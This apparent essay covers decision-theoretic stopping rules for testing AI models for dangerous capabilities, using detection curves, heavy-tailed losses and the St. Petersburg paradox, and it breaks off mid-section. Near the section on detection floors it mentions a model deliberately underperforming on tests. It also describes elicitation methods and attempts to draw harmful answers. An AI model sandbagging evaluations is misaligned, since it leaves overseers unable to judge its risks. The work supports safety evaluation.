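# Stopping rules for AI capability testing when a missed capability could be catastrophic

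## Deciding when to stop testing for a dangerous capability

Companies that build large AI models, and some governments, test the models for dangerous capabilities before release. These are abilities that could do serious harm if someone misused them or if the model acted on its own, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Testing costs money and delays the release, and no amount of it can prove that a model lacks an ability, so testers eventually have to stop while still uncertain. A stopping rule determines when to stop, based on the results and costs so far.

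One natural rule comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. It compares the cost of more testing with the expected loss from a missed capability, meaning a dangerous capability that testing did not reveal before release. The comparison gives sensible, finite answers for ordinary risks, but it becomes unreliable when a miss could be catastrophic or when nobody can put an upper limit on the harm.

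### What a clean result shows

A dangerous-capability test gives the model a task that stands in for the harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated computer networks for this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of these networks in every completed run, though it has no deliberately planted way in. AISI had disabled the two models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public versions would agree to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

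The successes show that the two models that broke in have the capability. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol show only that it did not break in with the tools, instructions and computing budget it had on those runs. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory bug) in one security benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

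Capability elicitation is the effort to find out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computing. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as giving the model access to a command line, choosing the best of many answers, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

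Computing power used during the test is probably the best-measured form of testing effort. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and testers usually cap the number. AISI and the security company Irregular raised the caps on a set of cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, in AISI's share of the work, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models could not solve those tasks. A cap limits performance most on long tasks, which matter most, because they use up the budget first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of cyber tasks by the time a skilled person needs to do them. When the cap rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could complete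 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

More testing effort does not always reveal more capability. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with very large inference budgets. On the cyber tasks, all ten models they compared were still improving at the 50-million-token cap. On a set of medical questions, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and nearly doubling the budget on a software benchmark added 0.3 percentage points. A plateau is some evidence that further testing would find little more, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a plateau is specific to the test set-up, and that different tools or a different division of the budget might raise it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes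 that a capability claim which omits how the capability was elicited describes only a testing configuration.

Companies sometimes report that they cannot rule out a dangerous capability. After early tests of its then unreleased model Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cyber. A model at that level could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

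Evaluators already use stopping rules that aim for a precise estimate. The software tool in AISI's *Optimal stopping* ends an evaluation when the estimate of a model's success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because in some tests one rare success is all that matters. Precision is a good target for a benchmark score, but it doesn't account for the harm that could follow from missing a dangerous capability.

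### What more evidence is worth

Expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $10 million. Expected utility applies the same calculation to a broader scale of value, which can include things that money measures badly. Standard decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility. The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect a decision to turn out if they get certain evidence first.

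The central theorem here, which the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, is that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of the decision that follows, and raises it if some possible result would change the choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies two forerunners of the theorem, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

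The proof is short. Let d* be the option that looks best without the evidence. Once the evidence arrives, d* is still available, so the option that looks best then must look at least as good as d*. That holds for every possible result, and so it holds for their average, weighted by probability. In symbols, with X for the result and U for utility:

E[U(d*)] = E( E[U(d*) | X] ) ≤ E( max over d of E[U(d) | X] )

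The theorem guarantees that good surprises outweigh bad ones in expectation, but true evidence can still lead someone to a choice that turns out worse. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines a person who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so the person plans to stay in. Then they learn, correctly, that it is not raining. Going out now averages 10, so they go out, but it is windy and they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had indoors.

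This result assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and updates probabilities by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that the evidence is true and picks out exactly one outcome from a fixed list of mutually exclusive ones. Pettigrew's version further assumes finitely many possibilities, to simplify the exposition. The result can fail if the decision-maker does not maximise expected utility. Some theories that permit strong aversion to risk or ambiguity imply that a rational person would sometimes pay to avoid learning something.

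In practice, gathering evidence uses resources, and Pettigrew subtracts their value from the benefit of the evidence. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer 2000, first published in 1961) applies utility and subjective probability to the economics of sampling, where the practical question is how many observations to make. On this approach, inquiry should end when no available evidence could both change the decision and be worth the resources needed to gather it.

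### The basic model

Suppose the developer judges before testing that a dangerous capability is present with probability π. Each unit of testing costs c and can be any fixed package of staff time, computing and other elicitation work. The detection curve, S(n), is the probability that n units fail to find the capability if it is present. It starts at 1 and falls as n grows. If the testers find the capability, the developer adds inexpensive safeguards and releases the model. If they miss it, the developer releases the model anyway, which causes a loss of L. Assume also that there are no false alarms and that the safeguards work.

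The developer then wants the n that minimises

cn + πS(n)L

The first term is the testing bill. The second is the expected loss that remains, and the factor πS(n) in it is the residual probability, the probability that the capability is present and still unfound when testing stops. One more unit adds c to the bill and takes π[S(n) − S(n+1)]L off the expected loss. So the developer should continue while

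π[S(n) − S(n+1)]L > c

and stop as soon as the next unit saves less than it costs. Looking one unit ahead is enough here provided the savings keep shrinking. If they could recover later on, the rule might stop too early.

In this model, testing is beneficial only when it finds a dangerous capability. If it finds none, the developer releases the AI system, as it would have done without testing.

In the running example, π is 1%, c is $50,000 and L is $1 billion. These numbers are illustrative and describe no real model. AISI reported an average cost of about $10 for an attempt capped at 50 million tokens, so $50,000 would buy 5,000 such attempts and leave nothing for salaries. The initial detection rate is 0.1 per unit, and the detection curve is exponential, S(n) = exp(−0.1n), so each unit has about a one in ten chance of finding a capability that all the earlier units missed. Other shapes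 are possible, and real curves may well fall more slowly.

Without testing, the expected loss is $10 million. Each unit of testing costs $50,000. The first unit reduces the expected loss by about $952,000, the twentieth by about $142,000, and the thirtieth by about $52,000. The thirty-first would reduce it by $47,000, which is less than the unit costs, so testing stops after 30 units, at a total cost of $1.5 million.

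| Units of effort | Testing bill | Residual probability | Expected loss remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 1% | $10.00 million | $10.00 million |
| 10 | $0.5 million | 0.37% | $3.68 million | $4.18 million |
| 20 | $1.0 million | 0.14% | $1.35 million | $2.35 million |
| 30 | $1.5 million | 0.05% | $0.50 million | $2.00 million |
| 40 | $2.0 million | 0.02% | $0.18 million | $2.18 million |
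| 60 | $3.0 million | 0.002% | $0.02 million | $3.02 million |

A developer who stops at 30 units accepts about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a billion-dollar loss. Under the rule, this is the right amount of risk, because reducing it further would cost more than it would save.

Treating n as continuous gives the stopping point directly. With λ for the detection rate,

n* = (1/λ) ln(πλL/c) = 10 ln 20 ≈ 30

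The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* derive a formula of the same form from an example in Morris DeGroot's 1970 textbook. In that example, each observation has a fixed chance of revealing the truth, whatever it is, and otherwise gives no information. Someone who can decide again after each observation therefore has no reason to stop before learning the truth, because uninformative observations leave them where they began. Capability testing differs because no observation can prove that the capability is absent, but each clean unit is evidence that it is. Thirty clean units lower the developer's probability that the capability is present from 1% to about 0.05%, at which point another unit is no longer worth running. Recalculating after every clean unit, instead of fixing n in advance, moves the stopping point by only a tenth of a unit.

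The expected loss from releasing the model untested is πL, or $10 million. Even a perfect test could save no more than this, so the developer should never spend more than $10 million on testing. Withholding the model would forfeit the value of release, B, which is $500 million. B does not affect the calculation yet, because it far exceeds the expected loss from releasing the model untested.

### When the loss is very large

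The $10 million limit on what testing can be worth depends on L. Whatever n the developer has reached, a large enough L would justify one more unit, so long as that unit has any chance of finding the capability. As L rises, the stopping point moves out slowly with the exponential curve and much faster with some slower curves. If L has no upper limit, no finite n satisfies the stopping condition, so a developer who follows the rule keeps testing forever and never releases the model. A coin-tossing game in *Sequential Decisions* has a similar structure. The player's pot slightly more than doubles with every win and vanishes at the first loss. One more toss always raises the expected reward, so a player who decides by comparing stopping now with tossing once more will keep tossing and is certain to end with nothing.

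Tiny probabilities can also dominate the calculation even when every number in it is finite. Suppose someone adds a second scenario to the running example, with a probability of one in ten million and a loss of $1,000 trillion. It adds $100 million to the expected loss, ten times as much as the original scenario. If the same detection curve applies to both, testing now stops at 54 units. It would stop at 31 if they had guessed one in a billion instead. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish those two probabilities, yet the choice between them changes spending on testing by more than $1 million, and larger imagined losses would widen the gap.

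The rule may also fail to give an answer. L is an average over many possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. In some heavy-tailed distributions, where very large harms become rarer only slowly, that average is infinite. Then πS(n)L is infinite after both 30 and 300 units of testing, for any detection curve that has not reached zero. The saving from one more unit is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so it cannot be compared with the $50,000 cost.

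## How required effort grows with the size of the loss

If L is finite, the rule always gives a finite stopping point, however large L is. Testing can save at most πL and each unit costs c, so at most πL/c units can be worth running, whatever the detection curve looks like. In the running example, that limit is 200 units.

This limit rises in proportion to the loss. For a $1 trillion loss, it is 200,000 units, which would cost $10 billion. The developer may be able to stop long before that, depending on the shape of the detection curve.

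### Three detection curves

If n can take any value, and not only whole numbers, the total cost cn + πS(n)L is lowest where a little more effort saves exactly what it costs:

−πL S′(n) = c

Here S′(n) is the slope of the detection curve, which is negative because the curve falls.

For the exponential curve, S(n) = exp(−λn), this gives the basic model's stopping point:

n* = (1/λ) ln(πλL/c)

Required testing grows with the logarithm of L, so multiplying L by 1,000 adds only ln(1,000)/λ units, or about 69 when λ is 0.1. Testing stops after 30 units if a miss would cost $1 billion, 99 units at $1 trillion and 168 units at $1,000 trillion. Each extra 69 units divides the residual probability by 1,000, which exactly offsets the larger loss, so the remaining expected loss is c/λ, or $500,000, at all three stopping points.

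Similar logarithms appear in sequential analysis, the branch of statistics that studies when to stop collecting data. In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised a test in which the experimenter keeps a running score of how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another and stops when the score crosses a boundary. The boundary depends on the logarithm of the tolerated error rate, so making errors a thousand times rarer adds a fixed number of observations. In 1959 Herman Chernoff studied experiments in which each observation adds to the total loss. When the loss from one observation is small compared with the loss from a wrong decision, the best sample size is roughly the logarithm of the second loss divided by the first, all divided by the information in each observation. For the exponential curve that information is λ. A clean unit is certain if the capability is absent and has probability exp(−λ)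 if it is present, so each one adds λ to Wald's score. This result assumes that every clean unit is equally informative.

On a power-law curve, later units are less informative. One convenient form is

S(n) = (1 + n/s)^(−a)

where s sets how soon the slowdown begins and a sets how steeply the curve falls afterwards. The slope is −(a/s)(1 + n/s)^(−(a+1)), and the stopping point becomes

n* = s[(aπL/(cs))^(1/(a+1)) − 1]

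The required effort now grows roughly as a power of the loss, L. With a = 1, it grows roughly with the square root of L, so when L is large, a thousandfold rise in the loss multiplies the effort by about 32. With a = 1 and s = 10, the same three losses require about 35, 1,404 and 44,700 units of effort. Testing at the last of these levels costs $2.2 billion and still leaves an expected loss of about $2.2 billion. A developer would rather withhold the model, because releasing it is worth only $500 million.

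A smaller a increases the required effort. With a = 0.5 and s = 5, which keeps the same initial detection rate, a loss of $1,000 trillion requires about 368,000 units at a cost of $18 billion.

The exponential curve and the power law with a = 1 would be hard to tell apart from early results. If the capability is present, the chance of finding it in the first unit is 9.5% on the exponential curve and 9.1% on the power law. But after 30 units, the chance of having missed it is 5% on the exponential curve and 25% on the power law.

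The detection curve may also have a floor, a probability f that the developer's methods would never find the capability however long they ran:

S(n) = f + (1 − f)exp(−λn)

n* = (1/λ) ln((1 − f)πλL/c)

With a floor of 5%, the developer should stop testing only half a unit earlier, because further units would cost more than they save. But no amount of testing can remove πfL of the expected loss. For a loss of $1 trillion, that is $500 million, equal to the value of releasing the model.

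| Loss from a miss | Exponential | Power law (a = 1, s = 10) | Exponential with a 5% floor | Expected loss that testing cannot remove, with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 30 units, $1.5 million | 35 units, $1.75 million | 29 units, $1.45 million | $0.5 million |
| $1 trillion | 99 units, $4.95 million | 1,404 units, $70 million | 99 units, $4.95 million | $500 million |
| $1,000 trillion | 168 units, $8.4 million | 44,700 units, $2.2 billion | 168 units, $8.4 million | $500 billion |

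### Where slow curves come from

The three curves correspond to different beliefs about how hard the capability is to find. Suppose each unit of testing has a fixed chance of finding it, but the developer does not know the rate λ. Then S(n) is the average of exp(−λn) over the values λ might have. If the developer is certain λ is 0.1, S(n) is the exponential curve. If the developer's uncertainty about λ is an exponential distribution with mean 0.1, which allows for much smaller values, S(n) is exactly 1/(1 + n/10), the power-law curve in the table. If the developer gives a 5% probability to λ being zero, the curve has a 5% floor.

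For a $1 trillion loss, two developers with the same average estimate of the detection rate could need 99 or 1,404 units of effort, depending only on how sure they are of that estimate. Clean results rule out the easily found versions of the capability first, so the more clean results a developer collects, the more likely it is that the capability, if present, is hard to find.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in data on repeated attempts. Earlier researchers had given models many attempts at each task in a set and counted a task as solved if any attempt worked. The negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the average failure rate when failures are rare, fell as a power law in the number of attempts. This was puzzling because a model that solves a task with probability p on each independent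 attempt fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows.

Schaeffer and colleagues re-analysed results for small language models on 128 maths problems, and for leading AI systems on 159 harmful requests that attackers had tried to get them to answer. On each task, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The power law came from a minority of tasks with tiny success rates, which dominate the average once the model has solved the rest. They prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the distribution of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The failure rate of one model, Llama 3 8B, fell faster than any power law. This fits the explanation, because attackers got the model to answer every request within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard cases.

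A developer looking for one dangerous capability faces a single task with an unknown p. The spread of difficulty across a benchmark's tasks can represent that uncertainty only if those tasks resemble the dangerous one. Repeating the same attempt is a weak form of elicitation, since a new tool or prompt can change p.

Evaluators can forecast some of the tail from smaller tests. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and used it to predict the power law. On artificial data with a known answer, this cut the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting the curve directly. The method has to assume how success rates too small to measure are distributed, and a catastrophic capability may well have such a rate.

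*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each query was to draw out a dangerous answer, rather than recording only whether it did so once. The queries asked Claude models about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. The highest of these probabilities followed a regular trend, which the paper used to extrapolate from sets of 100 to 1,000 test queries to as many as 90,000 queries. The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method helps predict rare answers to familiar kinds of query, but it assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones, so it cannot predict the effect of kinds of attack that nobody has tried.

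### Returns to a larger computing budget

Researchers mostly measure elicitation by the share of benchmark tasks a model solves as its budget grows. This is only an indirect guide to S(n), the chance of missing one particular capability, but it shows whether returns shrink quickly or slowly.

On cyber tasks they shrink slowly. In its work with Irregular, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A detection curve of this shape would be worse for the stopping rule than the power laws above. If S(n) falls in proportion to the logarithm of n, with slope −β/n, the stopping point is

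n* = βπL/c

and effort grows in direct proportion to the loss. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which is about 5 points per doubling. A detection curve with that slope would require about 16 units of testing at $1 billion and 15,500 at $1 trillion, at a cost of nearly $780 million. The pattern has to end eventually, since success cannot exceed 100%. AISI also warns that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. But the end was not in sight at the budgets it tried: in an experiment on a simulated network with up to 100 million tokens, AISI judged that performance would probably still improve beyond that.

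Results are more mixed across other subjects. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as having levelled off if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. All six models they tested on command-line tasks were still improving faster than that at 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points.

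Older models tended to level off sooner on the maths problems, while newer ones generally kept improving, so a developer cannot assume that a budget that was ample for its last model will be ample for the next. In a simulated 32-step network attack, two of the five models levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, was already completing most of the attack.

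Software engineering gives the best evidence of a real plateau. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is roughly how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to half. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate of its time horizon. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise reports that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it examines.

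These results count against extending the cyber pattern to every capability, but they do not establish a general limit. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher joelbkr writes that METR does not yet know the limits of token scaling, and that large software projects that divide into parts seem especially well suited to it. The research group Epoch AI built a benchmark with METR to test such work. Models must rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code, and they get a budget large enough for a serious attempt.

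Some plateaus come from how the testers divide the budget. On the medical questions, every model levelled off early when given one long attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%, although a real user would still have to pick out the good answer. When models received no feedback on these questions, every long attempt ended because the model had started repeating itself, so raising the cap further would not have helped.

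Splitting the budget is not always better. On the maths problems, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long one.

Feedback probably explains much of the difference between subjects. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports AISI's view that extra computing helps most when a model can check its work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and does little when feedback is missing or slow. Scores on a written test of biological skills may therefore level off early because the model gets no feedback on whether its ideas work, which an attacker with a laboratory could provide.

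According to the same article, the number of tokens an AI agent uses on a task follows a power law in the time a human expert needs for it, based on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks from AISI. A developer could use this relationship to set a minimum token budget for each attempt. Even thousands of failed attempts below that minimum would provide little evidence about whether the model can do the task.

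Irregular proposes another guide, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget at the low point is sensible for tasks that a model sometimes solves. But developers cannot use this measure to decide when to stop looking for a capability that has never appeared, because there is no low point without successes.

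### Returns to scaffolding and fine-tuning

Better scaffolding can greatly improve a result, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo on memory bugs, but it can also make no measurable difference. METR compared its general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researcher thought minor changes to the specialised scaffolds might still help moderately.

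The detection curve may therefore stay flat for a long stretch and then drop when somebody finds a better method. A developer that looks only one unit ahead would stop on the flat stretch. To avoid that, the developer has to estimate the value of trying a different method separately from the value of running the current one for longer.

Further training after pre-training also improves some capabilities more than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares pre-trained models with the best performance that models of similar training compute reach after further training. The pre-trained models were already close to that level on a knowledge test, but well below it on hard maths problems and on following instructions. Testing a model that has only been pre-trained could therefore measure its knowledge fairly well but underestimate what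 it could do with that knowledge after further training.

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model already has, or teach it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that before fine-tuning, a model with a hidden ability may score no better than a model without it. Yet the hidden ability may take so little data and computing to bring out that attackers with few resources could do it.

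Even knowledge that developers deliberately left out may take little training to add. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on text with only 3% of the usual share of documents about Rust, a programming language. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a similar model that had seen all the documents. Further training on the full text closed half of that gap, using only 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. The researchers also trained 12 smaller models without documents on astronomy, Rust or Chinese, and 11 of them closed half the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the tokens needed from scratch.

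The saving depended on how much else the model had learned. In a related experiment, the researchers withheld the names of capital cities and restored them at different points in training. Models starting from the last checkpoint needed less than 2% of the tokens required from scratch, while those starting from the three earliest checkpoints did not reach the target. Predicting words is much easier than carrying out a long attack, so these percentages may not apply to dangerous skills. They still suggest that a modest amount of fine-tuning can reveal more than many further attempts with an unmodified model.

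### What can leave a floor

An early formal model of capability testing shows how a gap in the tests can leave a high chance of a miss. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place dangers on a scale of severity and take the highest level that the tests detect as their estimate of how dangerous a system is. They call the detection rate at each severity the test sensitivity, r. If a system's true level is y and the danger threshold is y*, the chance of missing the fact that it has crossed the threshold is

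exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

With constant sensitivity, the chance of missing the crossing altogether falls exponentially, as in the basic model, but with distance beyond the threshold in place of testing effort. One example uses a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. If sensitivity is low but constant, testers miss the crossing just under 10% of the time. If sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, because nobody has built tests for the more severe dangers, the chance of a miss rises to 40%. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested range, the chance exceeds 80%. The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out the cost of testing and the size of the harm, so it can't be used to decide when to stop testing. It shows why running more of the existing tests is a poor substitute for building the missing ones.

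*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sets out what has to be true for elicitation to put an upper limit on the danger. One requirement is that the red team, the testers who play attackers, must be at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model. Redwood Research thinks that 100 full-time contractors could plausibly stand in for the likely number of lone terrorists. No red team could stand in for everyone who does machine-learning research. AISI similarly matches its elicitation to different attackers, who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford.

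Even a strong red team can only use the methods available when it runs its tests. Scaffolds and fine-tuning techniques improve after release, so Redwood Research recommends repeating the tests as conditions change. Repeating them works while the developer keeps the model on its own secure servers and can respond to the results. Once anyone can download the model, later results may come too late to act on.

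The other requirement is that the model does no worse in the tests than it would in use. It might do worse because it is averse to harmful tasks, or because it imitates how people would approach a task when a less human approach would work better. Fine-tuning on dangerous tasks can remove such problems only if they also appear in the training tasks and the training penalises them, and even then it may fail.

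Each of these conditions can fail. If the developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing, the training will not fix a weakness that affects only one of the test tasks. Human graders may not recognise work that is better than their own. Human demonstrations may teach a model the wrong strategy. On one set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts, so copying the experts might have made the agents worse. A model that deliberately underperforms on the tests can also create a floor.

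A developer can lower a floor by finding methods that work where its existing ones fail. In the running example, at a loss of $1 trillion, a new method that cut f from 5% to 4% would reduce the expected loss by $100 million, the cost of 2,000 units of testing. The hundredth unit of the old method would reduce it by less than $50,000.

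## When the expected loss is infinite

The average loss from a miss can be infinite even if every possible harm is finite. The simplest example comes from the St. Petersburg gamble, a game of chance that the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713 and Gabriel Cramer reduced to coin tosses in 1728. It is named after the journal in which Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli analysed it in 1738.

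Suppose that missing the capability causes $2 billion of harm with probability 1/2, $4 billion with probability 1/4, $8 billion with probability 1/8, and so on without end. In general, the harm is $1 billion × 2^j with probability 2^(−j). Each possible harm is twice as large as the one before and half as likely, so each adds the same amount to the average:

½ × $2 billion + ¼ × $4 billion + ⅛ × $8 billion + … = $1 billion + $1 billion + $1 billion + …

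The sum passes every finite amount. Yet three times out of four, the harm would be no more than $4 billion.

If the list stopped after J terms, the average would be J billion dollars and the developer in the running example would test for 10 ln(20J) units. With ten terms, the worst harm is about $1 trillion and testing stops after 53 units. With 20 terms, the worst harm is about $1,000 trillion and testing stops after 60 units. Even with 100 terms, when the worst harm is more than $10^39, testing stops after only 76 units. The amount of testing is modest in each case, but it grows without limit as the list gets longer, so the endless list has no stopping point.

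Testing that makes the gamble less likely does not reduce an infinite expected loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports Hájek and Smithson's observation that the paradox is contagious: any probability above zero of facing the gamble makes the whole expectation infinite. A developer who is almost sure that a miss would cost exactly $1 billion, but assigns a one-in-a-trillion chance to the gamble, has an infinite expected loss. Thirty clean units of testing divide that chance by 20, but the expected loss is still infinite.

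### Heavy tails

A heavy-tailed loss can have the same problem without any coin tosses. The standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the harm X is at least x0 and the probability that it exceeds any larger amount x is

P(X > x) = (x0/x)^α

The exponent α sets how quickly large harms become rare. If α is 1, a harm ten times as large is a tenth as likely to be exceeded. If α is 2, it is a hundredth as likely. The mean is

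E[X] = αx0^α ∫ x^(−α) dx, with the integral running from x0 to infinity

This integral is finite only if α is above 1, and the mean is then αx0/(α − 1). The mean is 11 times x0 when α is 1.1 and 101 times x0 when α is 1.01. The St. Petersburg harm is a discrete version of the borderline case, α = 1.

The table applies these losses to the running example, with x0 set to $1 billion. The last two columns use the exponential detection curve and the power law with a = 1 and s = 10.

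| α | Median harm | Chance of more than $1 trillion | Mean harm | Testing, exponential | Testing, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 billion | 0.0001% | $2 billion | 37 units | 53 units |
| 1.1 | $1.9 billion | 0.05% | $11 billion | 54 units | 138 units |
| 1.01 | $2.0 billion | 0.09% | $101 billion | 76 units | 439 units |
| 1 | $2.0 billion | 0.1% | infinite | no stopping point | no stopping point |
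| 0.9 | $2.2 billion | 0.2% | infinite | no stopping point | no stopping point |

Lowering α from 1.01 to 1 barely changes the median and raises the chance of a trillion-dollar harm by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. It would take data on an enormous number of past disasters to distinguish the two values, but only α = 1.01 gives a stopping point, because the expected loss is infinite at α = 1.

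Uncertainty about α makes this worse. Any positive probability that α is 1 or less makes the mean infinite. So does a uniform distribution for α between 1 and 2, because the mean grows so fast as α approaches 1 that its average over that range is infinite.

Estimates of α at or below 1 are common for real disasters. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber risks and from nuclear accidents, 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, and below 1 for deaths in pandemics. One study of operational losses at banks found values between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six were below 1, but only two were significantly so.

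Chen and Wang accept that the world contains a finite amount of money, which implies that no real loss can have an infinite mean. They still defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better, and because imposing a bound or a thinner tail can give varying or misleading results. The average of any set of past losses is finite, but it may never settle as more losses are added. In the St. Petersburg example, it would typically be around $10 billion after a thousand incidents and around $20 billion after a million.

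None of these estimates is about harm from AI models. The usual methods estimate α from the largest few per cent of a long list of past losses, and no such list exists for a new dangerous capability. A developer could use the figure for cyber losses, but would be guessing that the new harms follow the same pattern as cyber losses.

A developer also cannot infer the tail of the harm from the tail of its cause. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of heavy tails in environmental economics, contrast the strength of hurricanes with the damage they do. The most intense hurricane on record exceeded the previous record by about 1%. Damage is far more spread out. After adjustment for changes over time, the second most costly hurricane since 1980 did 44% more damage than the third. Similarly, models with similar scores on a capability test could do very different amounts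 of harm, depending on who misused them and against what targets.

Insurance works badly for losses like these. With ordinary risks, holding a tenth of each of ten independent losses is safer than holding one whole loss. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) finds the reverse for Pareto losses with infinite means, where it is better to hold a single loss than to spread across several. Developers therefore could not make such a risk manageable by agreeing to share one another's losses.

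### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A developer who starts with a thin-tailed distribution may still get an infinite expected loss. In the dismal theorem, which the economist Martin Weitzman set out in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the expectation becomes infinite just because the width of such a distribution is unknown.

Weitzman models C, the world's future consumption after climate damage, on a scale where consumption today is 1. In the simplest case, the logarithm of C, called Y, has a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known centre μ and an unknown spread σ. A larger σ makes both very good and very bad futures more likely.

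The first ingredient is a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about σ before seeing any data. Weitzman uses a power law:

p(σ) ∝ σ^(−k)

A prior of this form does not depend on the units of measurement, which is one reason statisticians use it to represent ignorance. A large k makes large values of σ very improbable but not impossible.

We then make N independent observations of Y. (Weitzman writes n for this number, but here n stands for units of testing.) Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of each observation. At large values of σ, each observation contributes a factor of about 1/σ, so the updated distribution falls as σ^(−(N+k)).

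To predict the next value of Y, Weitzman averages the normal curve over all the values σ might have. With v for the average squared distance of the observations from μ, the result is

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(Nv)]^(−(N+k)/2)

This is a Student-t distribution. Near the centre it looks like a bell curve, but far from it the density falls only as a power of the distance, |y|^(−(N+k)). Weitzman gives it N + k degrees of freedom, while the usual convention would give it N + k − 1. More degrees of freedom make the tails thinner, but they still follow a power law.

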